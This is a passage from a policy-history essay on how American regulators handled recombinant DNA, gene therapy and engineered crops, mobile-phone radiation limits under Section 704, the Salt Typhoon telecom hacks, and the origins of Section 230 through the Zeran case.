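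The conference also omitted biological weapons. Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency that May to ask whether the treaty against such weapons covered recombinant DNA. He explained that the conference had not discussed the question because its members were more concerned about public health. The historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers deliberately excluded military, industrial and medical uses. In an email reproduced in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, she says they had to do so because the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls.

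Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds two facts that most participants did not know. Members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme, and Berg had discovered a few weeks earlier, to his horror, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were seeking a patent on a central technique. Cobb thinks that if the patent effort had become known, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. The narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days, but it also defined the subject for the officials who took over.

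### The 1976 guidelines and the fight over a federal law

NIH published its guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments by presumed risk and set precautions for each category, including physical measures, up to sealed laboratories, and the use of weakened organisms. They banned some experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment. But they bound only institutions that took NIH money, and NIH could punish violations only by withholding it. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reported that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily.

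NIH therefore both funded and regulated the research, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had promoted and regulated reactors. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who sat on the advisory committee, defends the arrangement in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He notes that biologists depended on federal grants, that the committee met in public, and that it came to include people from outside science. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tested a gene treatment on two patients abroad without permission in 1980, NIH cut his funding. The arrangement worked less well in 1977, when NIH officials learned from a journalist that researchers in San Francisco had cloned the insulin gene with a carrier NIH had not yet certified.

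Some local politicians did not want to leave the matter to NIH. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of a Harvard laboratory. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend the riskier permitted experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the question. As Time's *Doomsday* reported, the city council overrode Vellucci the following February and let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. This is some of the best evidence that NIH's guidelines were reasonable, because people with no stake in the research examined them and arrived at nearly the same rules.

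The biologists feared that other places would be less accommodating. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the governor vetoed it only after furious lobbying by biologists such as Norton Zinder, who had helped write the 1974 appeal for a moratorium.

Concern in Congress crossed party lines at first. *Germ Line Gene Editing* notes that two Republicans co-sponsored a 1975 bill by Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, to set up a study commission. Kennedy's 1977 bill went much further. According to Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories*, published in the *New York Times* that summer, it would have created an eleven-member national commission, including six people who had never worked in biological research, with power to license and inspect laboratories. A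 milder House bill would have given that job to the health secretary, advised by a committee on which DNA researchers were a minority.

Scientists campaigned hard against Kennedy's version. At two research conferences that summer, 277 participants signed protests. Some of them thought the House bill was the best they could hope for, since it might protect them from local politicians. Harvard wanted a federal law for the same reason. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the university withdrew its support from the House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Harley Staggers, a West Virginia Democrat and senior member of the responsible House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. Wright's history of the dispute, *Molecular Politics*, calls biomedical research an "affected industry", which seems fair.

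The scientists also had new evidence. About fifty researchers met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ. Tests on human volunteers suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama reported that he had made a version so weak that it could multiply only under special conditions. Curtiss was a persuasive witness because in 1974 he had circulated a sixteen-page letter arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's. He now regarded experiments with K-12 as harmless, according to the National Library of Medicine.

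Kennedy put off his bill in September 1977, two months after the Falmouth report reached NIH. The House legislation died in committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other, and another attempt failed in 1978. It is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the lobbying. The findings concerned only one strain of one bacterium, although the bills covered every organism. The people who presented the findings also wanted to get on with their work.

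Still, the findings held up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that Congress's technology advisers thought early fears of escaped microbes were mostly ill-founded. By the mid-1980s scientists had done at least 100,000 recombinant experiments without a known illness, and nearly 90 percent of such work was exempt from the guidelines, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, adds that the call for a moratorium had surprised infectious disease specialists, and that once those specialists joined the discussion, the risks looked overstated. The choice of participants at Asilomar may therefore have made the laboratory risk look larger than it was, as well as keeping other questions out.

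### The Coordinated Framework

Without a statute, companies remained free to ignore the guidelines. This mattered more once they had products to sell, some of which would have to be used outside the laboratory. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to spray crops with bacteria from which they had deleted a gene that helps frost form. NIH approved the test in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law under which the Atomic Energy Commission had lost the Calvert Cliffs case. A federal judge blocked the test, and in 1985 an appeals court kept it blocked until NIH had properly assessed the environmental effects.

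In the spring of 1984, the Reagan administration set up a working group to decide whether the country needed a new law. The group concluded that existing laws would mostly do, and its work led to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which still shapes American policy. The framework was meant to provide enough regulation to protect health and the environment, but with the flexibility "to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". The White House was more direct in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986), predicting that the policy would help American firms compete internationally.

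The main principle was to regulate products rather than processes. Officials were to consider what an organism was and how people would use it, not whether it came from gene splicing or ordinary breeding. Responsibility for regulating it then depended on its use.

| Agency | Main responsibility | Existing laws | Usual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Food, drugs, medical devices | Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act; Public Health Service Act | Approval of drugs before sale |
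| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Microbial pesticides and other engineered microbes | Pesticide law; Toxic Substances Control Act | Pesticide approval, or notice before manufacture |
| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Plants, plant pests, veterinary vaccines | Plant Pest Act and related laws | Permit before transport or release |

There were good reasons for this design. Existing laws could take effect at once, while a new one would take years, and a vaccine has little in common with a frost-resistant strawberry. There was also a strong scientific argument that gene splicing alone does not make an organism dangerous. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund, a critic of the framework, made this argument in a panel discussion that Rogers, Glass and colleagues (1989) published as *Enforcement of Regulations*. She said a carnation with a new colour is hardly a threat, whereas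 a microbe with an added toxin gene might be.

She complained that the government had not followed its own principle. USDA could regulate an engineered plant only as a possible pest, so it based its authority on the DNA from plant pathogens, which engineers usually used to carry genes into plants. That DNA was harmless in the finished plant. The weakness of this approach became obvious in 2011, when USDA decided it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass because its maker had used no pest DNA.

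Other gaps were already visible in the 1980s. Margaret Mellon of the National Wildlife Federation observed that the framework did not cover engineered fish or other vertebrates. Hoffmann (1989), in *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution*, found that EPA had still not issued several of the rules it had promised in 1986 and was asking companies to comply voluntarily. By May 1988, EPA had received sixteen notices for engineered products and refused none, though it asked for more information on every one it reviewed and placed restrictions on those it allowed. The lack of refusals could mean that the agency was accommodating or that the applicants were careful.

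Goldburg thought the real reason for the patchwork was that the administration wanted to avoid new legislation. She also objected that USDA had to promote biotechnology while regulating it. Richard Godown, who led the industry's trade association, replied that a bill would turn into a "Christmas tree", with every legislator adding something to it. He wanted to keep regulators, because he believed the public would reject products that no independent agency had reviewed.

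Democrats in Congress offered little resistance on the main point. Albert Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, had held hearings on the environmental hazards in 1983, but soon afterwards he told an Academy symposium that government "should help guide biotechnology, but it must not control it". In 1989 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, found no need for a new law to coordinate the agencies. But it wanted the president and Congress to survey what no agency was regulating, and to find out whether the agencies had chosen not to regulate it or lacked the power to.

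### From Quayle's council to Clinton

President George H. W. Bush put his vice president, Dan Quayle, in charge of the Council on Competitiveness, a group of senior officials who reviewed regulations that business found burdensome. The council took up biotechnology in 1991. In February 1992 the White House told agencies to use their discretion over releases of engineered organisms only where the risk was unreasonable, meaning that reducing it was worth more than it cost.

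Quayle announced the FDA's policy on engineered foods that May. The FDA would presume that most such foods were as safe as ordinary ones, and developers could decide whether to consult it before selling them. A food would need a special label only if it differed in some important way, for example by containing a new allergen. Some FDA scientists had objected to drafts of the policy. Linda Kahl, an FDA compliance officer, wrote that the agency's technical experts believed genetic engineering and traditional breeding led to different risks. Her memo became public through a lawsuit several years later. A federal judge upheld the policy in 2000 because the law allows an agency's leaders to overrule their staff.

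The change of party in 1993 made very little difference to biotechnology companies. President Clinton abolished the council within days of taking office but kept the policy. In 1994 the FDA cleared the first engineered whole food, a slow-ripening tomato whose maker had asked for a review. Just before Clinton left office in January 2001, the FDA proposed to require developers to notify it. It never completed the rule, although developers have generally consulted the agency anyway.

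### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. James Watson, who led NIH's part of the project, announced in 1988 that some of its money would go to research on ethical, legal and social questions. The share began at about 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5 percent of its genome budget on this research, and hardly any earlier technology had received so much funding for the study of its consequences.

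The programme fits the definition of absorption. The project's leaders accepted the concern and funded research on it, but the researchers could not delay any sequencing grants. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no reliable way to turn research into policy. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired its advisory group and later resigned, recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done.

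Its defenders reply that nobody had asked it to regulate. It trained people in a field that barely existed and gave early attention to the risk that insurers and employers would use genetic tests against people. Congress banned this use in 2008, with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. The law passed thirteen years after the first bill and does not cover life insurance. We can't know how much the research contributed to it.

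Absorption seems to have done less damage here than it did with the Fermi reactor. The programme could not stop the sequencing, but it may have had little reason to, because reading a genome harms nobody directly and what people do with the results can be regulated later.

### Gelsinger, StarLink and Vermont

Gene therapy was different because the experiments could kill people. From the mid-1980s, NIH's advisory committee reviewed proposed trials in public. The FDA also reviewed them, but in private. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee. Scientific societies and others objected, so he kept it but took away its power to approve trials.

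In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was eighteen, died four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with an altered cold virus carrying a gene. He had a liver disorder, but diet and drugs kept it under control. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported side effects in earlier patients. Their consent form also did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. The director of the institute running the trial held a stake in a company with an interest in the work. NIH asked researchers elsewhere about trials with the same type of virus and learned that they had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious problems.

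The FDA shut down the university's gene therapy trials. NIH required researchers to finish its public review before enrolling anyone, but the committee did not get its veto back. Many universities tightened their rules on financial interests. The case suggests that public review had been useful mainly for exposing problems to other researchers, though even a committee with full powers can't assess side effects that nobody reports.

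StarLink was a maize that made its own insecticidal protein. The EPA approved it in 1998 only for animal feed, because the protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies. In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products. The Centers for Disease Control tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them, although the test could not completely rule this out.

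There was no proven injury, but the regulators had failed to foresee that farmers and grain elevators would mix the two kinds of maize. Outsiders discovered the mixing with a laboratory test, and no agency had been checking for it. EPA then stopped approving crops for feed alone.

Congress ended the fight over labels by preempting state law. Vermont had passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically engineered food from July 2016. Food companies did not want fifty different rules, and that same month Congress passed a national standard that displaced Vermont's. The Senate approved it 63 to 30, with support from both parties, and President Obama signed it. Companies could use a printed statement, a symbol or a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone.

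Critics said this hid the information. Supporters answered that a prominent label would imply a danger that scientists had not found. Both were partly right. The national law introduced disclosure in the other 49 states but replaced the version Vermont's legislature had chosen with a weaker one.

### Britain's embryo regulator

Britain created a regulator with real power to oversee research on human embryos. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing scientists to study embryos under licence for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Many members of Parliament wanted a complete ban, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill that would have imposed one, but the bill ran out of time.

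Margaret Thatcher's government let members of Parliament vote freely on embryo research in 1990, though her health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, supported it. The resulting law made it a crime to create or use an embryo without a licence from the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The authority does not fund the research, and doctors and researchers may not chair it or make up a majority of its members.

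British scientists had a strong reason to want this regulator because they might otherwise have faced a ban, whereas American biologists in 1977 could reasonably hope to avoid a law. Opponents of embryo research say that the British authority has rarely refused an application and so mainly makes the work respectable. But it can refuse, and its approval has allowed work that politicians might otherwise have stopped. The United States has no equivalent authority. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, but private laboratories need no federal licence to do it.

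### Which fears did the evidence answer?

The fear that a laboratory bacterium would start an epidemic faded for good reasons. Several groups, including people who had favoured caution, studied the risk while NIH could still forbid experiments. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks this was prudent given what people knew in 1975.

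The evidence on releasing organisms took longer to gather and is less complete. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* describes a 1987 Academy paper that found no evidence that splicing genes creates unique hazards, and a 1988 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The auditors thought an ecological disaster unlikely but possibly severe, and they wanted to end some exemptions from review because the science did not justify them. By then regulators had permitted only about fifty releases, mostly small ones that they already thought safe. In 2002 another Academy committee criticised USDA for consulting too few outside scientists and giving the public too little say.

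In 2016, after two decades of commercial crops, an Academy committee read about 900 studies and found no good evidence that engineered foods were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. But it found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. Mellon had warned in 1989 that a herbicide-tolerant maize might be harmless as a plant and still lead farmers to spray more. Her concern fell outside a system that judged each product mainly by its own properties.

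In 1975 the organisers left out questions about human alteration, weapons and ownership, which no experiment on E. coli K-12 could have answered. Scientists, officials and judges took up these questions later and separately, often after the technique or the patent already existed. Crowding out is the better description of what happened to these questions.

### Industrial policy and the screening of synthetic DNA

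In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body created by Congress, reported that China was close to taking the lead. The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years, an office in the White House to coordinate policy, and simpler regulation of familiar products. Reagan's officials had cited competition as a reason for restraint in regulation, and the commission also cited it as a reason for public spending.

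Asilomar did not address biological weapons, which are now a central worry. Companies make DNA to order and post it to customers, so someone might buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Many companies voluntarily check each order against a list of known threats and verify who the customer is, but a buyer can look for one that does not. A framework the Biden administration issued in 2024 would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within ninety days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, although his administration's July AI plan had endorsed compulsory screening for federally funded institutions.

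In early 2026, no federal law required sellers to screen their orders. A condition on grants would leave out privately funded buyers, as the 1976 guidelines did. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed a bill to regulate the sellers instead. The Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business, would write the rules.

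## Mobile phones and telecom networks since the 1990s

In the 1970s, people who worried about recombinant DNA could take their case to a city council, Congress or a court. People who worried about phone masts had fewer options because of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed before most Americans owned a mobile phone. The Act barred towns and states from refusing a mast because of its radio emissions if the mast met federal limits. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses transmitters and has no medical expertise of its own, was responsible for setting those limits.

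### What Section 704 forbids

Both parties supported the Act. The House approved the final text by 414 votes to 16, and ProPublica's *House Vote 25* lists 236 Republicans and 178 Democrats in favour and no Republican against. The Senate vote on 1 February 1996 was 91 to 5, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 104th Congress > Senate > Vote 621*. President Clinton's administration had campaigned for such a law for two years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Communications Law Overhaul Is OKd by Congress* called its passage a big victory for him. These votes are weak evidence of what members thought about radiation, because most of the Act was about competition between telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. It also contained Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

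Section 704 leaves towns and states in charge of where companies put masts, but they may not ban wireless service or unreasonably favour one company over another. They must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons, backed by substantial evidence, for any refusal. They also may not regulate a mast "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if it complies with the FCC's emissions rules. Courts count effects on human health as environmental effects, so a council can refuse a mast because it would spoil a view, but not because residents fear it will make them ill.

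There was a sensible reason for this. A phone network needs masts in thousands of places, and a town council is no better at judging the biology than a federal agency. (AI companies later made a similar case against state AI laws.) But the arrangement only works if the federal limit is right, because a town that doubts it cannot act.

According to ProPublica, seventeen residents of Pittsfield, Massachusetts, reported headaches, dizziness, insomnia or confusion after Verizon switched on a mast there in August 2020. In April 2022 the city's health board ordered Verizon to shut the mast down, arguing that Section 704 covered only the approval of a site and not illness that began afterwards. Verizon sued in May. The city council would not pay for a legal fight, and the board withdrew its order a month later, so no judge ruled on the argument.

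### Why the FCC sets the limits

The FCC sets exposure limits because it approves transmitters, not because Congress chose it for its knowledge of biology. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, it needed a way to tell which transmitters might harm people. A company compares its equipment with the FCC's limits and has to prepare an environmental assessment only if people's exposure is likely to exceed them. In consumer information reprinted in a manufacturer's phone manual, the FCC has admitted that it cannot work out such limits on its own and adopts them from expert bodies.

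The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the obvious agency for the job, having led federal work on radio emissions and health since 1970. It spent about ten years preparing national limits and then gave up. Its head of radiation programmes, Richard Guimond, said that "we had to set priorities", as Microwave News reported in *EPA Phasing Out NIER Program; No RF/MW Guidance Planned* (1988). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate products that emit radiation, but it has never set a standard for phones.

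### The compromise of 1996

In 1993 the FCC proposed adopting a standard written by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which the wireless industry overwhelmingly supported. The EPA preferred 1986 guidelines from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a non-profit chartered by Congress. Gregson writes in *WIRELESS FOCUSES ON STYLE OVER SUBSTANCE ON RF* that the council's guidelines allowed for uncertainty about long exposure to weak emissions, while the engineers' standard did not.

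Three of the four FCC commissioners were comfortable with the engineers' standard. But the chairman, Reed Hundt, listened to the EPA, whose head, Carol Browner, refused to back down. Companies attributed this to politics, as Gregson (1996) reported in *FCC COULD SHIFT RF RADIATION EXPOSURE GUIDES FOR POLITICS*. A safety manager at Lucent, a telecom equipment maker, complained that the EPA had very little experience of the subject, although ProPublica credits the agency's experts with the most extensive government research on it.

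By July 1996 the companies had reluctantly accepted a mixture of the two standards, but they still worried that towns would treat any change as an admission that the old limits were unsafe. RCR Wireless' *EPA AND FDA RENDER SUPPORT TO NEW RF EXPOSURE GUIDELINES* reported that the companies secured wording meant to strengthen public confidence. Browner wrote to Hundt that the compromise met the EPA's concerns about public health. The FCC adopted it on 1 August, five days before the deadline Congress had set in Section 704.

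In its *Guidelines for Evaluating the Environmental Effects of Radiofrequency Radiation* (1996), the FCC started from a specific absorption rate of 4 watts per kilogram. This is the rate at which a body takes in radio energy. At about that level laboratory animals warmed by roughly a degree and stopped performing tasks they had learned. For the general public, the limit is a fiftieth of that:

4 W/kg ÷ 50 = 0.08 W/kg, averaged over the whole body

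A phone affects a small area, so it has a separate limit of 1.6 W/kg, averaged over any gram of tissue. Both limits protect people from heating but don't address whether weaker emissions could do harm in some other way.

The EPA won less than it appeared to. The FCC's *Update for Information On Human Exposure To Radiofrequency Fields From Cellular Radio* (1997) described the new limits for cellular masts as identical to the council's and essentially the same as the engineers'. The two standards differed mainly at higher frequencies, and for phones held against the head, the FCC used the engineers' limits.

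EPA officials had also made a potentially more important request, for a group of experts to study effects other than heating and develop permanent limits. ProPublica reports that the FCC never took this second step, and that within months Congress finished defunding the EPA's radiation group, a process that had taken several years. The EPA had been trying to leave the field since 1988. In 1993 it had itself proposed phasing out the work to help reduce the federal deficit, according to Microwave News (1993). Although the timing looks like punishment, the cut does not show that the industry asked for it. It is still a clear case of crowding out, because the agency that had pressed the FCC hardest could no longer do its own research.

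### The industry's own research

The industry had promised to do the research itself. In January 1993 David Reynard sued a phone manufacturer, claiming that its phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour, and phone companies' shares fell after he appeared on television. Within about a week, Tom Wheeler, who led the industry's trade association, announced a research programme. He told reporters that it would "re-validate the findings of the existing studies", according to The Nation's *How Big Wireless Made Us Think That Cell Phones Are Safe*. The programme was to spend $25 million over five years. In July 1996, when it was in its fourth year and the FCC was about to set its limits, Gregson reported that the programme had not yet produced any studies of cells or animals.

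The programme spent $28.5 million and commissioned more than fifty studies. Its director, George Carlo, had earlier played down the dangers of breast implants and dioxin in industry-funded work, and critics expected him to do the same for phones. Instead, Carlo wrote to the heads of the phone companies in October 1999 that users had more than double the risk of a rare type of brain tumour, and that phone radiation could damage genes. Wheeler replied that the association had never received the studies and that they had not been peer-reviewed. The Nation says that Carlo had briefed Wheeler repeatedly and that the studies had passed peer review.

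The results behind Carlo's letters were much weaker than the tobacco industry's secret knowledge about smoking, though The Nation compares the two. Joshua Muscat and colleagues published the brain tumour study, which the programme helped to fund, in 2000. They compared 469 patients who had brain cancer with 422 who did not, and found no higher risk among phone users overall. For the rare tumours the estimate was 2.1 times the normal risk, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 4.7, so chance could explain the increase. The patients had typically used their phones for only two or three hours a month, so the study could not settle whether heavy use is safe either.

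### What the appeals court decided

In March 2013 the FCC asked for comments on whether its limits on radio-frequency exposure still suited a country full of wireless devices. Wheeler became its chairman that November and left in 2017 with the inquiry still open. In December 2019 the FCC closed it without changing the limits. Several campaign groups and individuals sued, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was one of the lawyers on their brief.

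In August 2021, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* found that the FCC had not adequately explained why it kept its limits despite evidence about harms other than cancer, such as damage to sperm or memory. They ruled this way even though the law required them to be very deferential on technical questions. The court had to decide only whether the FCC had explained itself, not whether phones are harmful.

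The FCC had mostly quoted the FDA, which had announced that the "totality" of the evidence showed no harm but gave no reasons for discounting the studies that suggested otherwise. The FCC added that no health agency had asked for stricter limits. The judges replied that an agency's silence does not show whether it has looked at the evidence. The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Department of the Interior about the effect of masts on migratory birds. In its answers about children, long-term exposure and phone testing, the FCC had assumed that emissions below the limits are harmless, so the judges rejected those too.

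The FCC won on the question of cancer. It had argued that two recent rat studies were weak evidence about people, partly because the animals had absorbed radiation over their whole bodies and at higher levels than phone users do. The judges accepted this explanation, though they criticised the FCC for not mentioning that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed radio emissions as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011. They sent the remaining issues back to the FCC and left the 1996 limits in force.

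The case showed a weakness in how the two agencies divided the work. The FCC, not the FDA, could change the limits, but it had nobody to judge the biology. The FDA had the scientists but had not explained its conclusions. This allowed a form of absorption, in which a concern that reached either agency could end up with the other.

### What the studies found

The most alarming evidence came from the government. In 1999 the FDA asked the National Toxicology Program, a federal laboratory programme, to test phone radiation on animals, and the results came out in 2018. The main experiments exposed rats and mice for about nine hours a day over two years, starting before birth for the rats. The rats absorbed 1.5, 3 or 6 W/kg over their whole bodies, about 19 to 75 times the whole-body limit for the public.

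The scientists reported "clear evidence" of a rare heart tumour in male rats. They tested two kinds of phone signal. At the highest dose, five of 90 males developed the tumour with one signal and six of 90 with the other, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. They found no such clear effect in female rats or mice. Oddly, the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones. The Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a study of 2,448 rats in the same year, using much weaker emissions meant to resemble those from masts. The study also found more of these heart tumours, but only in males at the highest dose.

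Laboratories in Japan and South Korea have since repeated part of the American experiment, each exposing 70 male rats at 4 W/kg. Neither found a significant increase in tumours. This counts against the original result, though less than it might seem, because each laboratory would have expected only two to five heart tumours at the American rates, and an effect is easy to miss with numbers that small.

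The World Health Organization commissioned reviews of this evidence, and their findings on cancer differ. In 2024, Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of people and found with moderate certainty that mobile phone use does not raise the risk of brain tumours, even after many years of use. In 2025, Meike Mevissen and colleagues reviewed 52 animal studies and found with high certainty that radio emissions can cause heart and brain tumours in male rats. Mevissen's team relied heavily on the American and Italian experiments and wrote before the Asian results appeared.

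The reviews have not settled the argument. Critics attacked three of them in 2024, according to Microwave News (2024). Mevissen has accused the World Health Organization of interfering with the animal review, telling a Swiss journalist that "they tried to tell us how to do our work" (Microwave News, *A Rare Look Behind the RF Curtain at WHO*, 2026).

The studies of people deserve more weight because they examine human health at realistic doses. Brain cancer has also not become noticeably more common in the United States, although the share of Americans with a mobile phone rose from about one in six in 1996 to nearly all adults. A large effect would probably have shown up by now, though a small one among the heaviest users might not have. The evidence on other harms is weaker, especially for fertility, where animal studies have found some effects but the studies of men are too poor to support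 a conclusion.

Campaigners often argue from the number of studies that report effects. Henry Lai, a bioengineer at the University of Washington, found that 67 percent of independently funded studies reported biological effects, compared with 28 percent of industry-funded studies. The gap is a good reason to distrust the industry's research, but it does not show that the independent studies were right, because a count weights careless and careful experiments equally, and a biological effect need not be harmful.

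### How exclusion feeds distrust

Critics such as Theodora Scarato, one of the people who sued, call the FCC a captured agency (EHN). They have some evidence that the industry tried to shape what the public heard. In a leaked 1994 memo, Motorola described having "war-gamed" research that found DNA damage. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control advised caution about using phones, then softened the advice after an industry consultant complained. But the charge of capture fails if the 1996 limits protect people well enough, however badly the FCC has behaved.

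The FCC has given its critics little reason to trust it. In May 2026, almost five years after the ruling, a group of scientists was still asking Congress and the FCC for a formal review of the limits (NTXE News). In September 2025, the FCC proposed restricting the fees, design conditions and delays that towns can impose on masts, which are the powers Section 704 left them. The FCC argues that slow permits hold back better coverage. This is often true, but residents who already suspect that officials are hiding something will probably take the proposal as confirmation.

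When a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed Harvard's DNA experiments, the city had the power to refuse them. Pittsfield's health board also read the research and questioned scientists. Verizon's expert told the board that the residents' problems might be psychological. He may have been right, but Verizon did not need to convince anyone, and its lawsuit ended the discussion. More hearings would not have persuaded everybody, but somebody would have had to answer the residents' questions.

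Distrust of this kind reached the cabinet when Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025. In January 2026 his department announced a study of electromagnetic radiation and health to look for gaps in knowledge. The FDA took down web pages that had described phones as safe. New research is welcome, since the court had found the government's reasoning so weak. But Kennedy has said for years that wireless radiation causes cancer. A reassuring result will therefore be unusually credible, while the industry will respond to an alarming one by questioning who ran the study, as critics did with Carlo's programme.

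### Salt Typhoon and the repealed security ruling

While campaigners argued about radiation, telecom companies were vulnerable to hacking, a danger that proved real. In the autumn of 2024, news reports revealed that hackers had been inside American phone networks for months or longer. The US government linked the group, which Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon, to Chinese intelligence, but China denied involvement. By the end of the year, officials had identified nine American telecom companies as victims. The hackers took records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by people in politics and government, and got into the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

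The hackers used ordinary methods. Officials said that at one company a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers. In other cases hackers used flaws that already had fixes. By then Congress, with support from both parties, had spent several years paying small carriers to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Requiring the large carriers to run their own networks more carefully would instead have put the cost on the carriers.

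In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, the FCC's Democratic majority ruled that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The act obliges carriers to make wiretaps possible for the police and to prevent unauthorised ones. The FCC also proposed that carriers write plans for managing security risks and certify every year that they had done so. Trade associations for the wireless, cable and telephone companies asked the FCC to reconsider.

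On 20 November 2025 the FCC repealed the ruling and withdrew the proposal by two votes to one, with both Republicans in favour and the only Democrat against. Brendan Carr, the chairman, argued that the ruling misread the 1994 law, which he said covers wiretaps and not everything a carrier does with its network. He also thought the ruling too vague to make anyone safer, since it did not say which precautions were enough. He preferred narrower rules for particular weak points, such as undersea cables, along with voluntary steps that carriers had agreed to take, including fixing known flaws faster, tightening control over who could log in and sharing more information about attacks.

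Anna Gomez, the Democrat, replied that the FCC was throwing away the only enforceable response it had made to the intrusions. She did not object to working with the companies, but said that unenforceable agreements would not stop hackers working for a foreign state.

Carr's legal argument was serious, and a court might well have struck the ruling down. A general duty can also produce more paperwork than security. But the FCC could have answered both objections by writing a narrower rule for carriers' networks before it repealed the old one. It relied on voluntary promises instead, which fits the definition of absorption more closely than anything in the dispute over radiation. Everyone involved accepted that the risk was real, but they disagreed about whether the FCC should be able to punish a company for neglecting it.

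Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the companies have kept their promises. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major hacks, had begun investigating Salt Typhoon, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 before they could finish. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, asked AT&T and Verizon for an outside firm's security assessments of their networks. In February 2026 she said the companies had blocked the release of those assessments.

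## Social media from legal immunity to distrust in both parties

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped towns from judging the safety of phone masts, also gave websites immunity from many lawsuits. Under its Section 230, nobody may treat a website as "the publisher or speaker of any information" that somebody else provided. Someone defamed in a post can therefore sue its writer but not the site. Section 230 also protects a site that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent or otherwise objectionable.

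Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote Section 230 in 1995 in response to a New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. An anonymous user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud, and the judge held Prodigy to the same standard as a newspaper because it screened its users' posts. Another judge had earlier found CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts, not liable. The safest course for a company was therefore not to screen. Cox and Wyden wanted companies to be able to moderate posts without fear of liability, and the House adopted their amendment by 420 votes to 4.

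### How Zeran widened the immunity

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. AOL promised to remove the post, but new ones kept appearing, and by the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL, arguing that Section 230 protected it as a publisher but not as a distributor. A distributor, such as a bookseller, is liable only for defamation it knows about, and Zeran had told AOL about the posts.

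In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for a unanimous federal appeals court. He held that a distributor is one kind of publisher. He also thought that if a complaint were enough to make a company liable, the company could be penalised for leaving a post up but not for taking it down. It would then have a "natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether they were true or false.

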